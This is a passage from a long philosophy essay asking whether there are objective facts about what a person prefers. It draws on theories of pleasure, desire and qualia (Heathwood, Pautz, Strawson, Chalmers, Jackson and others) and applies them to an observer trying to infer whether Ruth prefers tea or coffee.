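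But it requires the common source to be one thing. Schroeder identified the human learning signal with the release of dopamine, yet Berridge and Robinson's dopamine-depleted rats still learned to dislike a sweet taste. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005) reports that mice without dopamine learned where to find food if they were given caffeine first. Schroeder could answer that a different chemical can do the same job, since the learning is what matters. But that makes the kind look less like a bacterium and more like a role that different chemicals can fill, which again raises the question of why this role should define desire.

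The cold-water experiment is also a problem for Schroeder. Whatever the students' brains learned from the two trials led them to favour the longer one. Because he identifies desires by what drives learning, he may have to say that the students really did want the longer trial more, although the most natural description is that they made a mistake. He might say instead that they desired only the absence of pain and that their memories misled them, but he would then need a way to tell from the learning system alone that the memories were misleading.

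Preference could also be like jade, which is a less comfortable comparison than tuberculosis. In the nineteenth century, chemists found that people had been using the word "jade" for two different minerals, and no further fact about the stones could show that only one was real jade. If preference is like jade, an observer who knew what each mechanism in Ruth ranks highest would not be missing a fact about her. But a helper deciding whether to bring her tea or coffee would still need to know which ranking to follow.

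## Is liking a feeling, and does the feeling settle what a person prefers?

Veedrac would not have accepted that "preference" might be as loose a word as "jade". The last comment under *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes preference a matter of liking, and liking a matter of objective fact. If the liking is felt, as Veedrac's mention of qualia suggests, the argument has these steps:

1. To prefer one thing to another is to like it more.
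2. To like something is to have a certain feeling about it.
3. It is an objective fact which feelings a person has and how strong they are.
4. So it is an objective fact what a person prefers.

Veedrac didn't mention how strong feelings are, but the argument depends on it. If tea and coffee both please Ruth and there is no fact about which pleases her more, her feelings are real but don't rank the two drinks.

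### Are there facts about what people feel?

Galen Strawson (1994), in *Mental Reality*, gave a simple reason to think there is always a fact about whether a creature is having an experience. An experience is still an experience however faint it is, just as a positive number is still positive however close it is to zero. So at any moment a creature either is having some experience or isn't. Strawson thought it plausible that this is true even of grubs, though we may never find out whether they have experiences.

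Strawson did not think the same of the word "mental". Suppose someone loses all visual experience but can still sort circles from squares by sight, as some people with brain damage can make correct guesses about things they don't consciously see. Is their sorting still a mental ability? Strawson thought that a question like this may have no single right answer, even with more information, because the word isn't precise enough. "Preference" could be imprecise in the same way. Some questions about preference might then have no answer, even if every feeling were definite.

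Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, argues that what an experience is like must be definite too. Pautz imagines Lewis's Karl on a planet where every black object has a red one sealed inside it, and a fast chemical process links the two colours. Some philosophers think we experience whatever our brains have the function of detecting. But Karl's brain responds to the black surface and, through it, to the red interior, so on their theory there may be no fact about whether the object looks black or red to him. Pautz finds this incoherent, since the object must look some way to Karl.

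Pautz and Strawson make the third premise plausible for the presence and quality of feelings. They don't show that every pair of feelings has strengths we can compare.

### What do pleasures have in common?

Most philosophical work on liking is about pleasure, and much of it starts from the heterogeneity problem, which is that pleasures seem to have no feeling in common. Derek Parfit compared the pleasures of drinking when very thirsty, listening to music, solving a puzzle, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy, and found no quality that they all share. If he is right, it is hard to see how liking could be a feeling.

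Bramble (2013), in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, defended the unfashionable view that pleasant experiences share a distinctive feeling. On this theory, for an experience to be pleasant is just for it to contain the feeling of pleasure. Bramble suggests that Parfit couldn't find this feeling because it may be spread through an experience in small amounts, which makes it hard to attend to separately.

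Roger Crisp, Shelly Kagan and Aaron Smuts also think that pleasures are alike in how they feel, but they think feeling good is more like a tone of the whole experience than a separate ingredient in it. Kagan compared it to loudness. A trumpet and a thunderclap can both be loud, though neither contains an extra sound that makes it loud.

Attitude theorists do not look for a feeling that all pleasures share. Fred Feldman holds that a sensation is a pleasure if the person feeling it takes a certain favourable attitude towards it. Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, defended a version in which the attitude is desire, so that, roughly, a sensation is a pleasure if the person wants to be feeling it. On this view, quenching thirst and watching a tragedy have something in common, because we want both experiences while we are having them.

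Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, describe a shoulder massage that feels pleasant at first but unpleasant once it has gone on too long. In their view, the sensation stays the same, but the person's feeling about it changes from positive to negative. An attitude theorist can say that the person stopped wanting it. Bramble would presumably say that the total experience changed because it lost its pleasant feeling.

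The theories also disagree about whether a sensation's unpleasantness explains why we want it to stop, and Veedrac has to take a side. Felt-quality theorists think that a sensation is unpleasant because of how it feels and that we want it to stop for that reason, so they can agree with Veedrac that people avoid misery because it is bad. On Heathwood's theory, a sensation is unpleasant because we want it to stop.

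Some philosophers, including Eden Lin and Daniel Pallies, have combined the two approaches. In *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure*, Pallies argues that pleasant experiences are those that dispose us to desire them because of how they feel. These experiences need not have a feeling in common.

If Ruth enjoys her tea, the observer would have to look for something different on each theory:

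| Theory | What makes the tea pleasant to Ruth | What the observer has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive feeling | The experience contains the feeling of pleasure | That feeling, somewhere in the experience |
| Shared tone | The experience as a whole feels good | How good the experience feels |
| Attitude | Ruth favours the taste or wants to be having it | Ruth's attitude to the taste |
| Hybrid | How the tea tastes disposes Ruth to want the taste | The taste, the disposition, and the link between them |

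On the attitude theory, Veedrac's argument risks being circular, because the observer would have to know what Ruth wants before it could tell what she enjoys. At least for sensations, Heathwood's theory seems to rule out Armstrong's suggestion that people might be trying to avoid happiness and failing, because a sensation that someone wants to be rid of isn't a pleasure. But when we reverse the sign of everything Ruth wants, we also reverse which of her sensations are pleasures. On one description, she wants the taste of tea and enjoys it. On the other, she wants to be rid of the taste, dislikes it, and reliably drinks more. If the observer knows only that the taste is warm and slightly bitter, it can't tell which description is right.

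The felt-quality theories avoid the circle, and some evidence for them doesn't depend on finding a common feeling by introspection. A person may notice that a fridge's hum had been bothering them only when it stops. The hum seems to have been unpleasant all along, though they had no attitude to a noise they weren't aware of. In *Unknown pleasures*, Bramble (2020) argued that Feldman and Heathwood have no good answer to cases in which people are entirely unaware of a pleasure or pain at the time. But an attitude theorist could say that people can have attitudes they are unaware of, or that the hum became unpleasant only in memory. Either suggestion is hard to check, because nobody can report on an experience while failing to notice it.

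One solution is to stop relying on introspection. *From the Heterogeneity Problem to a Natural‐Kind Approach to Pleasure* (2023) proposes treating pleasure as a natural kind, as Schroeder treated desire. We would then learn what pleasures have in common by studying them, as chemists did with samples of gold. An observer with complete knowledge would be well placed to do this, but what it found might not be a feeling, since some researchers think the brain process behind liking can occur without being felt. Veedrac could welcome such a discovery as an objective fact about liking, but it would be a fact about brains that an observer at the second step could already know.

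### Pain that people don't mind

Patients with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows brain damage, say that a pinprick hurts but don't seem to mind it. Some of them smile or laugh during the test and don't try to pull their hands away. If we take their reports at face value, an observer that knew only that these patients were in pain would be wrong if it assumed they wanted the pain to stop.

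Attitude theorists can easily explain the condition by saying that the patients have the sensation but have lost the dislike that makes it unpleasant for the rest of us. A felt-quality theorist can say instead that ordinary pain has two felt parts, a sharp or burning sensation and an unpleasantness, and that the patients feel only the sensation. Both explanations fit what the patients say and do. An observer who knew what a pinprick was like for the patients and for everyone else could tell which is right, because only the second requires something to be missing from the patients' experience. Some of these patients also fail to react to threatening gestures, which suggests that they may have lost a more general concern for their bodies' safety.

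Lewis imagined the opposite case, a madman who feels pain as we do but has no motive to prevent or get rid of it. Smithies and Weiss extended the example to a madman who feels attracted to pleasure but tries to prevent it, and feels averse to pain but pursues it. They thought this description makes sense, and concluded that what makes a feeling positive or negative is part of how it feels, not its power to motivate us.

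If they are right, this helps Veedrac a good deal. Two people might both eat chocolate every evening. One finds it delicious. The other finds it revolting, but a fault in their brain drives them to eat it. An observer could tell them apart by knowing what the chocolate is like for each of them, but not by knowing only their choices. The perverse description of Sam would then be true of some possible people and false of others, including Sam if he enjoys his chocolate.

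Lewis drew a different conclusion from his madman. He treated the madman like the faulty calculator and held that he is in pain because he is in the state that makes most people wince and pull away. On this account, the madman's pain still depends on a causal role, but it is the role the state plays in other people. Smithies and Weiss need the further claim that pain could feel bad even if it moved nobody. A functionalist can reply that we find this easy to imagine only because we draw on the badness of our own pain, which comes with a strong urge to make it stop.

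### Wanting something without finding it attractive

Even if liking is a feeling, it may not be what people mean by preference. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) retells a story by Justin Gosling about a man who has worked indoors all morning and longs to go for a walk. As he gets up, a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who relies on him for company. He goes to visit, with a sinking heart. Afterwards he says he didn't want to visit at all. Someone might object that nobody forced him, so he must have wanted to visit more than to walk.

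Heathwood thinks both are right, because "want" has two senses. In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever they are disposed to try to get, so anyone who does something voluntarily wants to do it. The strength of such a desire depends on which things the person would choose over others. In the other sense, which Heathwood calls genuine attraction, a person wants something if it appeals to them and they view the prospect with some pleasure or enthusiasm. The man wanted to visit his acquaintance only in the behavioural sense.

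Warren Quinn's radio example shows how little the behavioural sense requires. Quinn imagined being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't do it to hear anything. Smithies and Weiss add that he isn't disposed to feel attracted to turning radios on, and conclude that he doesn't desire to do so. They argue that a basic desire, one we don't have for the sake of anything else, gives us some reason to act, while Quinn's state gives him none. Heathwood is willing to call the state a desire, but denies that satisfying it makes Quinn's life any better.

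Genuine attraction also gives attitude theorists a way to avoid the circle. Being attracted to something feels different from being averse to it. Heathwood holds that this difference is part of the attitude itself, not an extra feeling added to an otherwise neutral attitude. He also thinks that someone who is attracted to a thing and believes they have it thereby takes pleasure in it. If the attitude that makes tea pleasant is felt in this way, then an observer who knows all of Ruth's experience knows whether the taste attracts or repels her.

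But the distinction also undermines the premise that to prefer something is to like it more. Suppose you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, and you say you are full and let your friend have it. You crave the slice all evening, but you wouldn't change your decision if you could, because you think it was right. Heathwood says that you still prefer, in a perfectly ordinary sense of the word, that your friend got the slice, even though you were attracted to eating it yourself.

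Veedrac could answer that you must have found something attractive in your friend's pleasure, or something repellent in the thought of being greedy. Heathwood agrees that this is usually true. He thinks giving up the slice may even be best for you if your sympathy and guilt are strong enough. But people sometimes do what they think is right without any warm feeling towards it, and still prefer afterwards to have done it.

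The two senses can also give different measures of how strong a preference is. Heathwood borrows an example from Fred Feldman in which Lois, looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum, overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. Lois agrees, but she knows it won't happen and feels no emotion at the thought. Her desire not to be eaten by a dinosaur is among her strongest that day if we measure by what she would pay, but it is probably weaker than her desire for lunch if we measure by what she feels.

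Everyone would say that Lois prefers missing lunch to being eaten. To keep preference tied to feeling, Veedrac would have to look at what she would feel if the danger were real, which would certainly be stronger than hunger. That amendment is sensible, but it changes the argument by making Lois's preference a disposition to have a feeling rather than a feeling she has. The observer then has to know which imagined circumstances reveal that disposition.

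### Creatures that can't act

Strawson's weather watchers are imaginary creatures that show how much of preference might survive without any behaviour. They are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, but they can't act and aren't even disposed to try. One may hope for sun all morning and feel miserable when it rains.

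An observer that knew only behaviour would learn nothing about what weather watchers want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a weather watcher's policy is to do nothing in every situation, and every reward function fits that policy. But an observer that felt what a weather watcher feels when the clouds part would not doubt that it preferred the sun. If the story makes sense, preferring can't be the same as choosing or being disposed to choose.

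According to Atheist Ethicist's blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker seem to have found the weather watchers particularly troublesome for their own theory, on which a desire is a disposition to act. One could defend this theory by saying that the creatures would bring out the sun if they had the power. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, objects that if we allow conditions this broad, we can always say that anyone with a desire is disposed to act on it. The claim that desires are dispositions would then be trivially true.

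Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, accepts that the weather watchers refute the behavioural theory but finds little argument for Strawson's further claim that desire is essentially linked to pleasant and unpleasant experience. The criticism seems fair. A weather watcher's desire for sun also leads to hope, daydreams and disappointment, and a functionalist can say that this causal role inside its mind makes it a desire. The story removes behaviour but keeps both the feelings and their inner effects, so it can't show which of them makes a state a desire.

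### Starting with experience

Pautz gives the most detailed account of how feelings could help settle what someone wants. It uses Lewis's method but starts with the person's conscious experiences, which Pautz thinks depend on the brain but are not identical to any physical process in it.

One of Pautz's examples shows what this adds. Karl, now a starving prehistoric man without language, tastes vanilla ice cream for the first time and devours it for five minutes. Suppose beliefs and desires are sentences in a hidden code in the brain, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought. Halfway through, something scrambles Karl's code for ten seconds. The sentence for "this tastes horribly bitter and disgusting" appears where his beliefs are stored, and a sentence about having the disgusting stuff in his mouth appears where his desires are stored. The ice cream still tastes as good to him as before, and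 he keeps eating.

On Fodor's theory, Karl spends those ten seconds wanting to eat something he believes is disgusting. Pautz thinks this is obviously false. In Pautz's view, what a conscious being believes and wants can't change radically unless their experience changes or what they are disposed to do consciously changes. An observer who knew how the ice cream tasted to Karl could therefore ignore the scrambled code.

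The example rules out a sudden, secret change in what Karl wants, but not the possibility that he wanted to avoid the delicious taste for the whole five minutes and kept failing. To rule that out, Pautz needs a further principle that connects experiences with reasons. If Karl sees a rock flying at his head, he has a reason to believe that a rock is coming. If he is in severe pain, he has a reason to want it to go away. The correct interpretation of Karl is the one that makes him as rational as possible, given these reasons and what he is disposed to do. If several interpretations do equally well, he has only the beliefs and desires that they share.

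Suppose that Karl jumps out of the rock's way. One could say that he wanted it to hit him, believed that it was moving away, and thought that jumping would magically make it turn round. This fits his behaviour, but it makes him ignore what he sees and want something he has every reason not to want. The ordinary interpretation, that he saw the rock coming and wanted to avoid it, fits just as well and makes him far more sensible. Pautz would likewise reject the perverse description of Sam, on which he hates chocolate but systematically fails to avoid it. Chocolate tastes delicious to Sam, which gives him a reason to want it, and wanting it explains why he eats it.

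An observer following Pautz also wouldn't have to label parts of the brain, the task that worried Armstrong, because Pautz assigns beliefs and desires to the whole person, not to their internal states. Pautz allows for real irrationality. If someone's actions regularly clash with their experience, as they may in mental illness, the best interpretation will include strange beliefs or desires, though no more than it needs.

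Armstrong could reply that Pautz has only moved the normative assumptions. The interpreter has to know that severe pain is a reason to want it gone, that one should choose what has the best expected results, and how to balance the two when they conflict. Pautz admits that the theory is "up to its ears in normativity" and doubts that anyone can reduce these claims to something more basic. Lewis had hoped to reduce them, but Pautz argues that his attempt was circular because it used values to work out what people desire and then explained values by what people would desire to desire.

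So Pautz answers Armstrong only if there are facts about reasons and the observer knows them. At the third step we gave the observer every fact about experience, but no list of what people have reason to want. Veedrac would say it doesn't need one, having found it hard to believe, in the comments, that people in another world could take the feeling of suffering to be good and the feeling of happiness to be bad. On this view, anyone who knows what agony is like knows there is a reason to want it to stop. That is very plausible for agony, but it is much less plausible that an observer could learn from the taste of coffee how much reason Ruth has to drink it against her doctor's advice.

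Pautz agrees with Armstrong about a robot that functions much as Karl does but has no experiences. Pautz thinks that many interpretations of its beliefs and desires would be equally good and none would be best. Karl is different, according to Pautz, because he has experiences. If Pautz is right, Armstrong's mistake was to leave experience out.

The account becomes less helpful as wants get further from the senses. Pautz thinks that before Karl's tribe has a language, his experience gives him reasons only about fairly simple things, such as colours, people, small numbers and the near future. Suppose some hidden mechanism makes him wave his arms whenever there are exactly 167 shells in front of him. He might want to wave at 167 shells, or want to wave at 168 and always miscount. His experience favours neither explanation, because piles of 167 and 168 shells look the same to him. Even when Karl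 drinks, Pautz thinks it may be indeterminate whether he wants water itself or anything that looks and tastes like it.

Language extends what people can think about. Pautz proposes that once Karl understands and accepts a sentence such as "there are 167 shells", he believes what it means. But Pautz works this out only for belief, and it isn't obvious how to do the same for desire. If Karl accepts the sentence "I want democracy to survive", he comes to believe that he wants it, but he could be wrong. Many of the things people care about most are, like the survival of democracy, things they need language to think about.

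### Things people want but will never feel

People also have preferences about events they will never experience. A dying woman wants her children to do well after her death. Pallies, in *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, gives the example of a gardener who wants the tulips to have survived the winter. The gardener wants living tulips, not the pleasure of seeing them. Heathwood imagines a runaway trolley heading for five people, which you can divert onto another track where it will kill only you. If you pull the lever, you bring about the outcome you prefer, but you won't live to enjoy it.

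The dying woman may want her children to be all right, and not just the comfort of believing that they will be. Suppose she could choose between two futures, and would forget having chosen. In one, her children thrive, but she spends her last day believing that they are in trouble. In the other, they are in trouble, but she dies believing that they will thrive. Many parents would choose the first, giving up a day of comfort for something they will never feel.

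So a person doesn't always prefer the outcome that will feel best to them. But Veedrac's argument can still hold, because liking something doesn't require having it. The thought of her children doing well attracts the woman now, and the thought of them in trouble horrifies her. Smithies and Weiss think that desiring something is generally a disposition to feel attracted to the prospect of it, or averse to the prospect of it not happening. They distinguish desiring something from enjoying it. People look forward to a retirement that turns out to bore them, and dread a party they end up enjoying. A strong attraction can also be very painful, as when you long for someone who doesn't love you back.

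This reply works well for the dying woman and probably for most of what people care about deeply. It also explains why she still wants her children to do well while she is asleep, since she would feel the attraction if she woke and thought of them. It works less well for preferences that come from judgment. A man may think that a distant famine matters far more than his football team and vote accordingly, though the team's defeats upset him more. If felt attraction decides what he prefers, he prefers a win for his team to an end to the famine, though his vote and considered opinion suggest otherwise. Smithies and Weiss don't have to accept this result, because they apply their theory only to basic desires and allow that beliefs about what is valuable can also give people reasons to act. But then some of what he prefers depends on his beliefs and not directly on his feelings.

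Philosophers also disagree about what a felt pull is directed at. Smithies and Weiss hold that feelings of attraction are about things, and that at least some of what they are about belongs to the feeling itself. Strawson believed that understanding a thought is an experience in addition to any words or images that go with it. If they are right, an observer who knew exactly what the woman's feeling was like might thereby know that it was about her children's future. Pautz denies that such experiences exist and thinks that pleasures, pains and emotions present us only with bodily qualities. In that case the observer would find a warmth in her chest, perhaps some pictured faces, and the words "let them be all right" running through her head. To work out what she wanted, it would still have to look at how she and the people around her use those words.

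## Could an outside observer know how our feelings feel?

An observer must know how Ruth's tea tastes to her before it can use that taste to work out what she prefers. In the last comment under *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Veedrac supposed that the observer had gained this kind of knowledge through pure analysis, presumably by reasoning from everything else it knew. Nobody has ever learned how coffee tastes through pure analysis, and some philosophers think nobody could.

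### Mary's black-and-white room

In 1982, the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, studying the world on a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about colour vision, including which wavelengths a ripe tomato reflects, what they do to the eye and the brain, and why people then say "red". One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought she would obviously learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew every physical fact, he concluded that some facts about experience aren't physical.

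At the second step, the observer is in Mary's position for all human feelings. It knows exactly what coffee does to Ruth's tongue and brain, but if Jackson's argument works, it doesn't know how coffee tastes to her.

Physicalists, who think that everything is physical, have replied in several ways. Lewis thought that Mary gains abilities, not information. She can now recognise, remember and imagine red, just as someone who learns to ride a bicycle gains a skill that no book could give them. In that case the observer isn't missing any fact about Ruth. Other physicalists think that Mary meets an old fact in a new way, like someone who knows that George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* and then hears that Eric Blair did. Daniel Dennett thought she would learn nothing. In his version, pranksters give her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object, and she recognises the trick at once because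 she knows how her brain ought to respond to yellow. He thought we expect her to be surprised only because we fail to imagine how much "every physical fact" covers. Jackson later gave up his conclusion and became a physicalist.

Veedrac's supposition makes good sense if Dennett is right, because a good enough analyst could then work out everything there is to know about feelings. If Mary only comes to know an old fact in a new way, the observer already knows the fact about Ruth's tea, but not under the description Veedrac cares about, which is how it feels. If Jackson's original argument was right, no amount of analysis can tell the observer how it feels.

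The observer could try to get round the problem by perfectly simulating Ruth's brain inside its own mind, so that it tastes what she tastes. This would be closer to having her experience than to analysing it, but it might still be a good way to find out. It works only if copying a brain's computations also copies its feelings. If it doesn't, nothing in the simulation would reveal the failure, since the simulated Ruth would praise her tea either way.

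### How much follows from the basic facts?

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the laws of nature and the position of every particle, and could calculate everything else from them. David Chalmers, in *Constructing the World* (2012), asked what such an intellect would really have to start with. He argued that four kinds of truth are enough:

| Kind of truth | What it covers | What the observer might not know without it |
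|---|---|---|
| Physical truths | Where all matter is, and the laws it obeys | Nearly everything about Ruth's brain and her kitchen |
| Truths about experience | What each conscious state is like, and the laws connecting such states to physical ones | How tea tastes to Ruth |
| A "that's all" clause | The list of basic truths leaves nothing out | That no undetectable ghost shares her breakfast |
| Self-locating truths | Who and where the reasoner is, and what time it is now | Whether her breakfast is already over |

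According to Chalmers's scrutability thesis, for any truth, an ideal reasoner could know without further evidence that it holds if these basic truths do. To support the thesis, he imagined a "cosmoscope", a device that stores the basic information and lets its user zoom in on any place and time and sample any experience. The user could settle any ordinary question, such as who broke a certain window in 1850. Since the device adds only calculation and display, the answers must already follow from the basic information.

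"Ruth prefers tea" is not on Chalmers's list. If Chalmers is right and the sentence is true, the observer at the third step could work it out, provided it understood the word "prefers" as we do. If even an ideal reasoner with that understanding couldn't work out which drink Ruth prefers, then she has no definite preference. Armstrong and Veedrac could both accept this and still disagree about what the observer would find.

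Chalmers allowed that moral truths might not follow from his list, in which case the reasoner would also need moral principles. If Pautz's account of wants is right, the observer may need principles about reasons too.

Now suppose we remove the truths about experience from the list. Dualists, who think experiences are something over and above the physical, would say the observer has lost information it can't recover. On their view, the remaining truths fit a world in which Ruth's tea tastes pleasant to her, one in which it tastes foul, and one in which she feels nothing. Some physicalists would say the observer has lost nothing, because it can deduce how the tea tastes from the physical truths, just as it can deduce that a gas is hot from the motion of its molecules.

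But Cutter and Crummett's *Psychophysical Harmony* notes that most physicalists today accept that reasoning alone can't tell us which physical state is which experience, even if experiences are entirely physical. On this view, Ruth's enjoyment is physical, but the observer can't know about it from the physical facts without a further premise.

In *Zombies! Zombies?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusts the intuitions behind such gaps. When we imagine a zombie, a being physically identical to a person but without experience, we may overlook a contradiction, just as someone who checks only 3, 5 and 7 may conclude that all odd numbers are prime. A superintelligent observer might see a connection between brains and feelings that philosophers have missed. The warning is fair, but nobody has yet found such a connection, so the question remains open.

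The observer could also use what people say as evidence. People often talk about how things feel, which would be odd if they felt nothing. But *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* argues that beings without qualia would talk about them too. Even if such talk does show that Ruth has feelings, it may not show which feelings she has.

### Could pleasure feel bad to someone who acts as we do?

Inverted Ruth is an imaginary woman whose brain and behaviour match Ruth's exactly. Like Ruth, she sips her tea, smiles, says it is delicious and asks for another cup. The only difference is that the brain state that feels pleasant to Ruth feels unpleasant to her, and vice versa. This reversal is the felt counterpart of reversing the signs of the reward function. Her case differs from that of the person who finds chocolate revolting but eats it because of a fault in their brain, since a scan could reveal that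 fault but no scan could tell Inverted Ruth from Ruth.

If Inverted Ruth is possible, an observer at the second step couldn't tell which of the two women it was studying. It already has every observation it could make, and asking wouldn't help because both women give the same answers. Choosing the simplest theory wouldn't help either, since a set of laws connecting brain states to feelings is about as simple as the same set with "pleasant" and "unpleasant" swapped. And if the brain's physical workings fully explain what people type, an inverted Veedrac would also have written that anyone who denies their preference for happiness over agony is factually mistaken.

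At the third step the observer knows how the tea feels to each woman, but it still has to decide what Inverted Ruth prefers. She prefers tea in the behavioural and functional senses but not in the phenomenal sense, because tea feels worse to her than coffee does. Cutter and Crummett make a point about words that can help here. Someone whose experiences of red and green were swapped would still be right to call a tomato experience "reddish", because in their language the word would refer to the experience tomatoes give them. But someone whose pleasure and pain were swapped would probably be wrong to call an experience good in itself.

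"Like" in "I like tea" can be read in two ways. If it refers to whatever feeling goes with sipping and smiling, Inverted Ruth is right about what she likes, but a feeling then counts as liking because of its role, not its quality. If it refers to a feeling that is good in itself, she is wrong every time she says what she likes. Veedrac needs the second reading, because they think misery is bad in itself and not merely because people avoid it.

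### James on burning and breathing

In 1890, many scientists thought that feelings have no effects. The biologist T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the work of the engine without influencing it. William James replied in *The Principles of Psychology* that this theory can't explain why pleasures usually go with things that benefit us and pains with things that harm us. For example, starvation, suffocation, burns and poison feel bad, while eating when hungry and resting when tired feel good.

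Herbert Spencer had used natural selection to explain why pleasant experiences are usually beneficial and unpleasant ones harmful. James thought this explanation worked only if feelings influence behaviour. If they do, an animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and die within minutes. But selection can't act on feelings that have no effect on behaviour. Burning might then feel delightful and breathing agonising, since animals would flee from fire and keep breathing anyway. James admitted exceptions, such as drunkenness, which is harmful but delights many people. He thought these involved only experiences that are not vital or not universal.

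In *Harmony in a panpsychist world*, Bradford Saad (2022) argues that this pattern poses no special problem for Huxley's side, because anyone can attribute the match to the laws of nature and the initial conditions of the universe, whether or not they think feelings have effects.

James also assumed that pleasure, if it does anything, makes animals seek more of what causes it. His drowning animal dies because pleasure keeps its head under water. Suppose instead that pleasure drove animals away and pain drew them closer. Natural selection would then favour animals that found food agonising and fire delightful, and they would seek food and avoid fire just as we do. Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought* likewise argues that such "pain-pleasure inverts" would reproduce as successfully as we do, so an evolutionary explanation of our feelings already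 assumes that we aren't inverts. Evolution can explain why burns hurt, given that pain makes animals pull away, but it can't explain why pain has that effect. So it doesn't rule out Veedrac's worry about a species that seeks its own worst feelings.

The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch thinks we can know, just from understanding pain, that if pain has any power, it makes whoever feels it try to get rid of it. This would fill the gap. Cutter and Crummett grant that it is at least hard to imagine pain having very different effects within the mind. But they see no contradiction in a pain that puts out a candle on the other side of the world, or one that moves particles in the brain in ways that don't help anyone avoid it.

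If both points are right, Inverted Ruth could be trying to put down the cup while her hand keeps lifting it and her mouth asks for more, which would be horrible for her. She would be a real case of what Armstrong suggested about people in general, someone who aims at one thing and reliably does the opposite.

### The argument from psychophysical harmony

Cutter and Crummett use "psychophysical harmony" to mean that our feelings suit our behaviour and the way we describe those feelings. They begin by assuming that dualism is true and that physical causes fully explain what brains do. On these assumptions, separate laws of nature link brain states to feelings. One of these laws links pain, which gives us a reason to avoid things, to the brain state that makes us avoid them. It could have linked that state to pleasure instead. The laws would even have been simpler if they had linked every brain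 state to the same experience of a buzzing noise.

Saying that one brain process causes both the feeling and the behaviour does little to explain why the two fit together. Cutter and Crummett compare two machines that print words and make sounds. One always makes a crunching sound before it prints "HIGH", and a shared cause inside the machine could easily explain that. The other makes a high-pitched sound before "HIGH" and a loud one before "LOUD". A shared cause would explain why each word goes with some sound, but not why the sound fits the word's meaning. Saying that the sounds influence the printing wouldn't be enough either, since they could do so in countless ways that have nothing to do with meaning.

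Cutter and Crummett conclude that harmony is evidence for God, because God would have reason to create beings whose feelings make sense of their actions. They illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose someone starts out thinking that God is a tenth as likely to exist as not, and that harmony is 50 times as likely if God exists as if God doesn't. After taking harmony into account, they should think God is five times as likely to exist as not.

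Montesinos, Collier and Lawal (2023), in *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony*, reply that several theories of mind remove much or all of the argument's force. One is the kind of physicalism on which the physical facts logically determine what people feel. Saad agrees that harmony needs explaining but takes it as evidence for panpsychism, the view that conscious subjects exist almost everywhere in nature. On this view, feelings and behaviour don't match in most subjects, and we belong to a small group in which they do. Finding some harmony among so many minds is less surprising, just as a monkey typing a sonnet is less surprising if monkeys have typed a vast number of pages. Pautz, whose account of wants starts from experience, admits having no good answer to the problem.

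An explanation of harmony could also help the observer, if it had evidence for one. If it knew that God or some law of nature had matched feelings to suitable behaviour, it could infer from Ruth's smile that she was enjoying her tea. Saad once proposed such a law, under which an experience causes whatever physical state is the most appropriate response to it. But the evidence for such explanations is harmony itself, and an observer that doesn't yet know how anything feels doesn't know that harmony exists.

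Human scientists don't have this problem. They know from their own lives that pain goes with pulling away, and they can reasonably assume that other people are similar. The observer could reason in the same way if it had feelings. Without them, it would have no basis for a first guess about Ruth's feelings. If it had feelings that didn't suit its behaviour, its first guess might be exactly wrong.

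### Why functionalists reject inversion

Functionalists would say that we have described Inverted Ruth incorrectly. On their view, pleasure is the state that makes people seek more of something, smile, remember it fondly and recommend it to friends. Inverted Ruth's tea puts her in a state that does all of this, so it gives her pleasure. They would say that this state can't be unpleasant, just as something that does everything a mousetrap does can't fail to be a mousetrap. If functionalists are right, an observer that knows every physical fact about Ruth can know whether her feelings are pleasant or unpleasant, because there is no further fact to discover.

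Cutter and Crummett reply that many functionalists can't use this argument. A functionalist can hold that pain is a functional state without knowing which one. If we can find out only by comparing people's feelings with their brains, then before we look, we can't rule out that pain is the state that makes people seek things. The argument works only for functionalists who, like Lewis, think that pain's functional role is part of what the word "pain" means.

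Against them, Cutter and Crummett imagine a disembodied mind whose experience is exactly like that of someone under torture. The experience has no connection to any behaviour or injury, but it seems just as bad. A functionalist can reply that nothing without the right causal organisation would have such an experience, and that we are again only drawing on our own pain when we imagine it. Which side someone finds right probably depends on whether they already think a feeling could exist without its usual causes and effects.

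Chalmers isn't a functionalist about experience, but he gave a different reason to doubt that two people with the same functional organisation could feel differently. To apply it to Ruth, suppose surgeons give her a spare circuit that does the same job as part of her brain but produces the opposite feeling, with a switch to change between them. Whenever they flick the switch, her tea changes from delicious to revolting or back. But since both circuits do the same job, she notices nothing and keeps drinking. Chalmers used colours as his example and found it hard to believe that anyone could miss such a change. It is even harder to believe that someone could miss a change from pleasure to disgust.

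This argument makes it unlikely that Ruth and Inverted Ruth could both exist under the same laws of nature. It doesn't show whether everyone's feelings are inverted. If the state that makes people drink tea felt bad to everybody, no switch of this kind would reveal it. But if the observer knew how tea felt to Ruth, it could apply that knowledge to anyone else whose brain was organised in the same way.

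### What if there are no qualia?

Illusionists think the whole problem arises because people misunderstand their own minds. Dennett told a story about two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who no longer enjoy the coffee they used to love. Chase says it tastes the same as ever, but he no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says he still likes the old taste, but the coffee no longer tastes like that to him. Either man could be misremembering. Brain scans might show whether a change happened early or late in taste processing. But if the taste is supposed to be separate from all the men's reactions to it, Dennett thought that neither they nor anyone else could establish who was right, and he concluded that no such separate thing exists.

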